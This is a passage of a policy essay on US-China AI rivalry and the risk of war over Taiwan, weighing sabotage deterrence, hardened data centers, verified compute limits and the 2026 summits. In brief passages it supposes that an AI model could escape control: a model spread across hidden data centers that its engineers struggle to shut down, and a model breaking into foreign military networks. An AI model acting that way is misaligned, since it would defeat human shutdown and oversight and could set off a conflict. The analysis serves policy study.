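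The main uncertainty is how Beijing would respond. If Taiwan ordered weapons that took five years to arrive, China might be tempted to act before then. Weapons that Taiwan has already stockpiled or can build quickly carry less of this risk. Taiwan would also need to limit its use of drones that fire without human approval, because they could start a flash war.

### Sabotage threats

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the United States and China can restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rival would disrupt the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling its training runs or, in an extreme case, by attacking its data centers. The rival would have a reason to do this whether it expected the project to succeed or to lose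 control of the AI. If the threat worked, it would discourage both a bid for domination and a reckless project.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states already deter each other from seeking AI dominance, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, but that governments need to keep this deterrence stable. It recommends that each side make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centers far from cities, and let the other side see some of what happens inside them.

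Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND think the threat would be unconvincing and dangerous. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory. Neither could count on intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat might also encourage each country to hurry, because one that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack. Each government would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and could easily attack by mistake.

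The first objection is strong against a plan to destroy a whole industry. Destroying every data center site that Epoch AI tracks would still leave more than half of the world's AI compute. The objection is weaker against a cyberattack on a single training run, which might delay the leading project for a few months. The objection that there is no clear threshold is harder to answer. AI companies release better models every few weeks, and a government would have to decide which of them justified an attack.

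Threats to sabotage AGI projects could be especially bad for Taiwan. If China tried to hack an American project and failed, its next step might be to attack data centers in Texas, on a nuclear power's own territory. Blockading Taiwan would be less drastic and would cut off the project's supply of new chips, so Chinese planners might see it as a middle step. Building chip plants in the United States would make a blockade less useful for this purpose.

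### AGI Rideout

Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Peace between the superpowers depended on each being able to survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither had to attack at the first sign of danger. Frelinger and Mueller also base their plan, AGI Rideout, on the Cold War. It calls for protecting the American AI industry and countering a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that leaders have as many options as possible once AGI exists.

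Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is similar but includes diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse, conceal and defend its data centers. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone.

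Both strategies would probably make war less likely, because an attacker would gain less by striking first. Neither would do much to slow a careless developer, although Mazarr includes work on aligning and controlling AI in his plans for resilience. Some of the protections could make a loss of control worse. If engineers had spread a model across hidden, well-defended data centers so that China could not disable it, they might have trouble shutting it down themselves. Inspectors would also find it harder to check what was running there. Governments could make shutdown easier by giving each site an independent way to switch off its chips, but Chinese hackers would then try to use it.

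Mazarr's confidence depends on superintelligence arriving in small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If superintelligence instead brought a sudden military advantage, hardened data centers would not protect a country without it. Chinese leaders who expected such a leap would still have a reason to attack beforehand.

### Verified limits on ASI projects

An agreement between the United States and China to limit ASI projects would address both dangers most directly, provided each country could check that the other was complying.

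Large AI projects need many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could look for. A government could declare its large data centers and let inspectors count the chips and check records of how they had been used. Intrusive inspections have precedents. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of each other's missile factories for 13 years. But a missile is much easier to recognize than a forbidden training run, which can look a lot like ordinary commercial work.

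The agreement would also have to specify what it limited. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than block models when their abilities outpace safety. Inspectors can measure compute, whereas deciding whether a model is safe enough currently depends heavily on contested judgment. But a fixed cap would gradually stop working. If developers became three times as efficient each year, negotiators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold progress still.

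Limits on AI might reduce the risk of war only if the two countries agreed to them early enough. Negotiators on Iran's nuclear program worried about "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb if it broke the deal. If a limit on AI left each country 18 months away from ASI and inspectors needed three months to discover cheating, the other country would have 15 months to protest, impose sanctions or restart its own project. If the limit left only three months, inspectors might not discover the cheating until the cheater reached ASI. Even an unconfirmed suspicion could then lead to an attack.

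Verification would be easier because chipmaking is concentrated in Taiwan. As long as TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, inspectors could use its records to trace most of the new supply, although they would still need access to China's own chip plants. A war over the island would disrupt those records and probably end the inspections.

Lifland favors an immediate pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. If talks failed, the United States would have lost some of its lead by pausing. But if it waited for a deal before slowing down, there might be too little time left to negotiate one.

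### What one company's delay achieved

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks shows how little a company can slow AI by itself. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company was moving the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. The delay was partly meant to make the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

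Amodei called a six-week delay by Anthropic "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that size. But Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days.

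The effect is so small partly because Anthropic is still doing other research and its competitors are still training models. The forecasters think this estimate, which comes from a model of AI progress, is slightly too low. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and planned to use its chips to refine them, in which case the pause would be part of its normal schedule.

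The delay may still have been worthwhile. If Anthropic makes its models harder to steal, it could prevent a theft that would erase much more than six weeks of the American lead. It could also find a flaw it would otherwise have built into its next model. The two-to-three-day estimate does not measure either benefit. The delay probably did not affect the risk of war, since Chinese leaders would have no reason to change their plans for Taiwan over a few days.

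Restrictions on using new models for AI research look more promising. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, the median delay would be about two months for AI research and 3.5 to five months for white-collar work. These delays are still much shorter than the many years Lifland thinks are necessary, which is one reason he considers an agreement with China likely to be essential.

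### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start talks on AI, the first under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Former officials told Chow they thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

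Xi was more concerned with Taiwan. He called it the most important issue between China and the United States and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* noted that the American summary of the meeting did not mention Taiwan.

At the September summit in Washington, the US and China formally established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, although Wu (2026) noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that China's statement gave few details. The memorandum could matter as much for Taiwan as the AI channel, because a collision between two ships is more likely to start a crisis than a rogue model is.

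Xi asked Trump for "prudence" on Taiwan and said he hoped the United States would oppose the island's independence. Washington's usual position is that it does not support independence, and *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) found no sign that the administration planned to change that position. Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wanted no new guardrails.

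By the time they met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump had moved some way toward Xi's position. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both armed forces followed this rule, automated weapons would be less likely to start a war in the Taiwan Strait. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a long list of them in a few seconds.

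Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define the term. He calls all AI "super intelligence", and the White House calls the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". His remark is therefore weak evidence that the two leaders discussed ASI, and weaker evidence that they discussed limits on it.

The incident channel is the most useful result so far for preventing both disasters. If an American model broke into Chinese military networks, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But two days before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing caused trouble when the two countries met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings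 notes that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

### Linking AI talks to Taiwan

Negotiating over the two risks together, which may seem sensible if they are connected, could give Beijing leverage over both. If Washington badly wanted inspections of Chinese data centers, for example, China could refuse to discuss them until the United States canceled an arms sale to Taiwan or announced that it opposed Taiwanese independence. China could also increase military pressure on the island, then offer to ease that pressure if Washington relaxed its chip controls.

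China has already used talks in this way, suspending discussions on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, urged Trump to make clear that he would base decisions about Taiwan, including arms sales, on the island's security needs and US law, and would not use them as leverage in negotiations with Beijing. That advice is hard to reconcile with the administration's treatment of the $14 billion arms package as something to bargain with.

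Linking the talks would also make them more fragile. Suppose negotiations on AI and on Taiwan each have an independent 80% chance of lasting through the year. The chance that both collapse is 4% if they are kept separate, but 36% if the failure of either ends the other.

AI and Taiwan can't be kept entirely separate in talks, because so many AI chips come from the island. Hsiao expects separating them to become harder, and wants Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case to Beijing for stability there. The two governments could also discuss how an AI accident might start a fight in the Taiwan Strait, and leave aside who should rule Taiwan. They could promise in writing to keep the incident channel open during any dispute over the island, when they would need it most.
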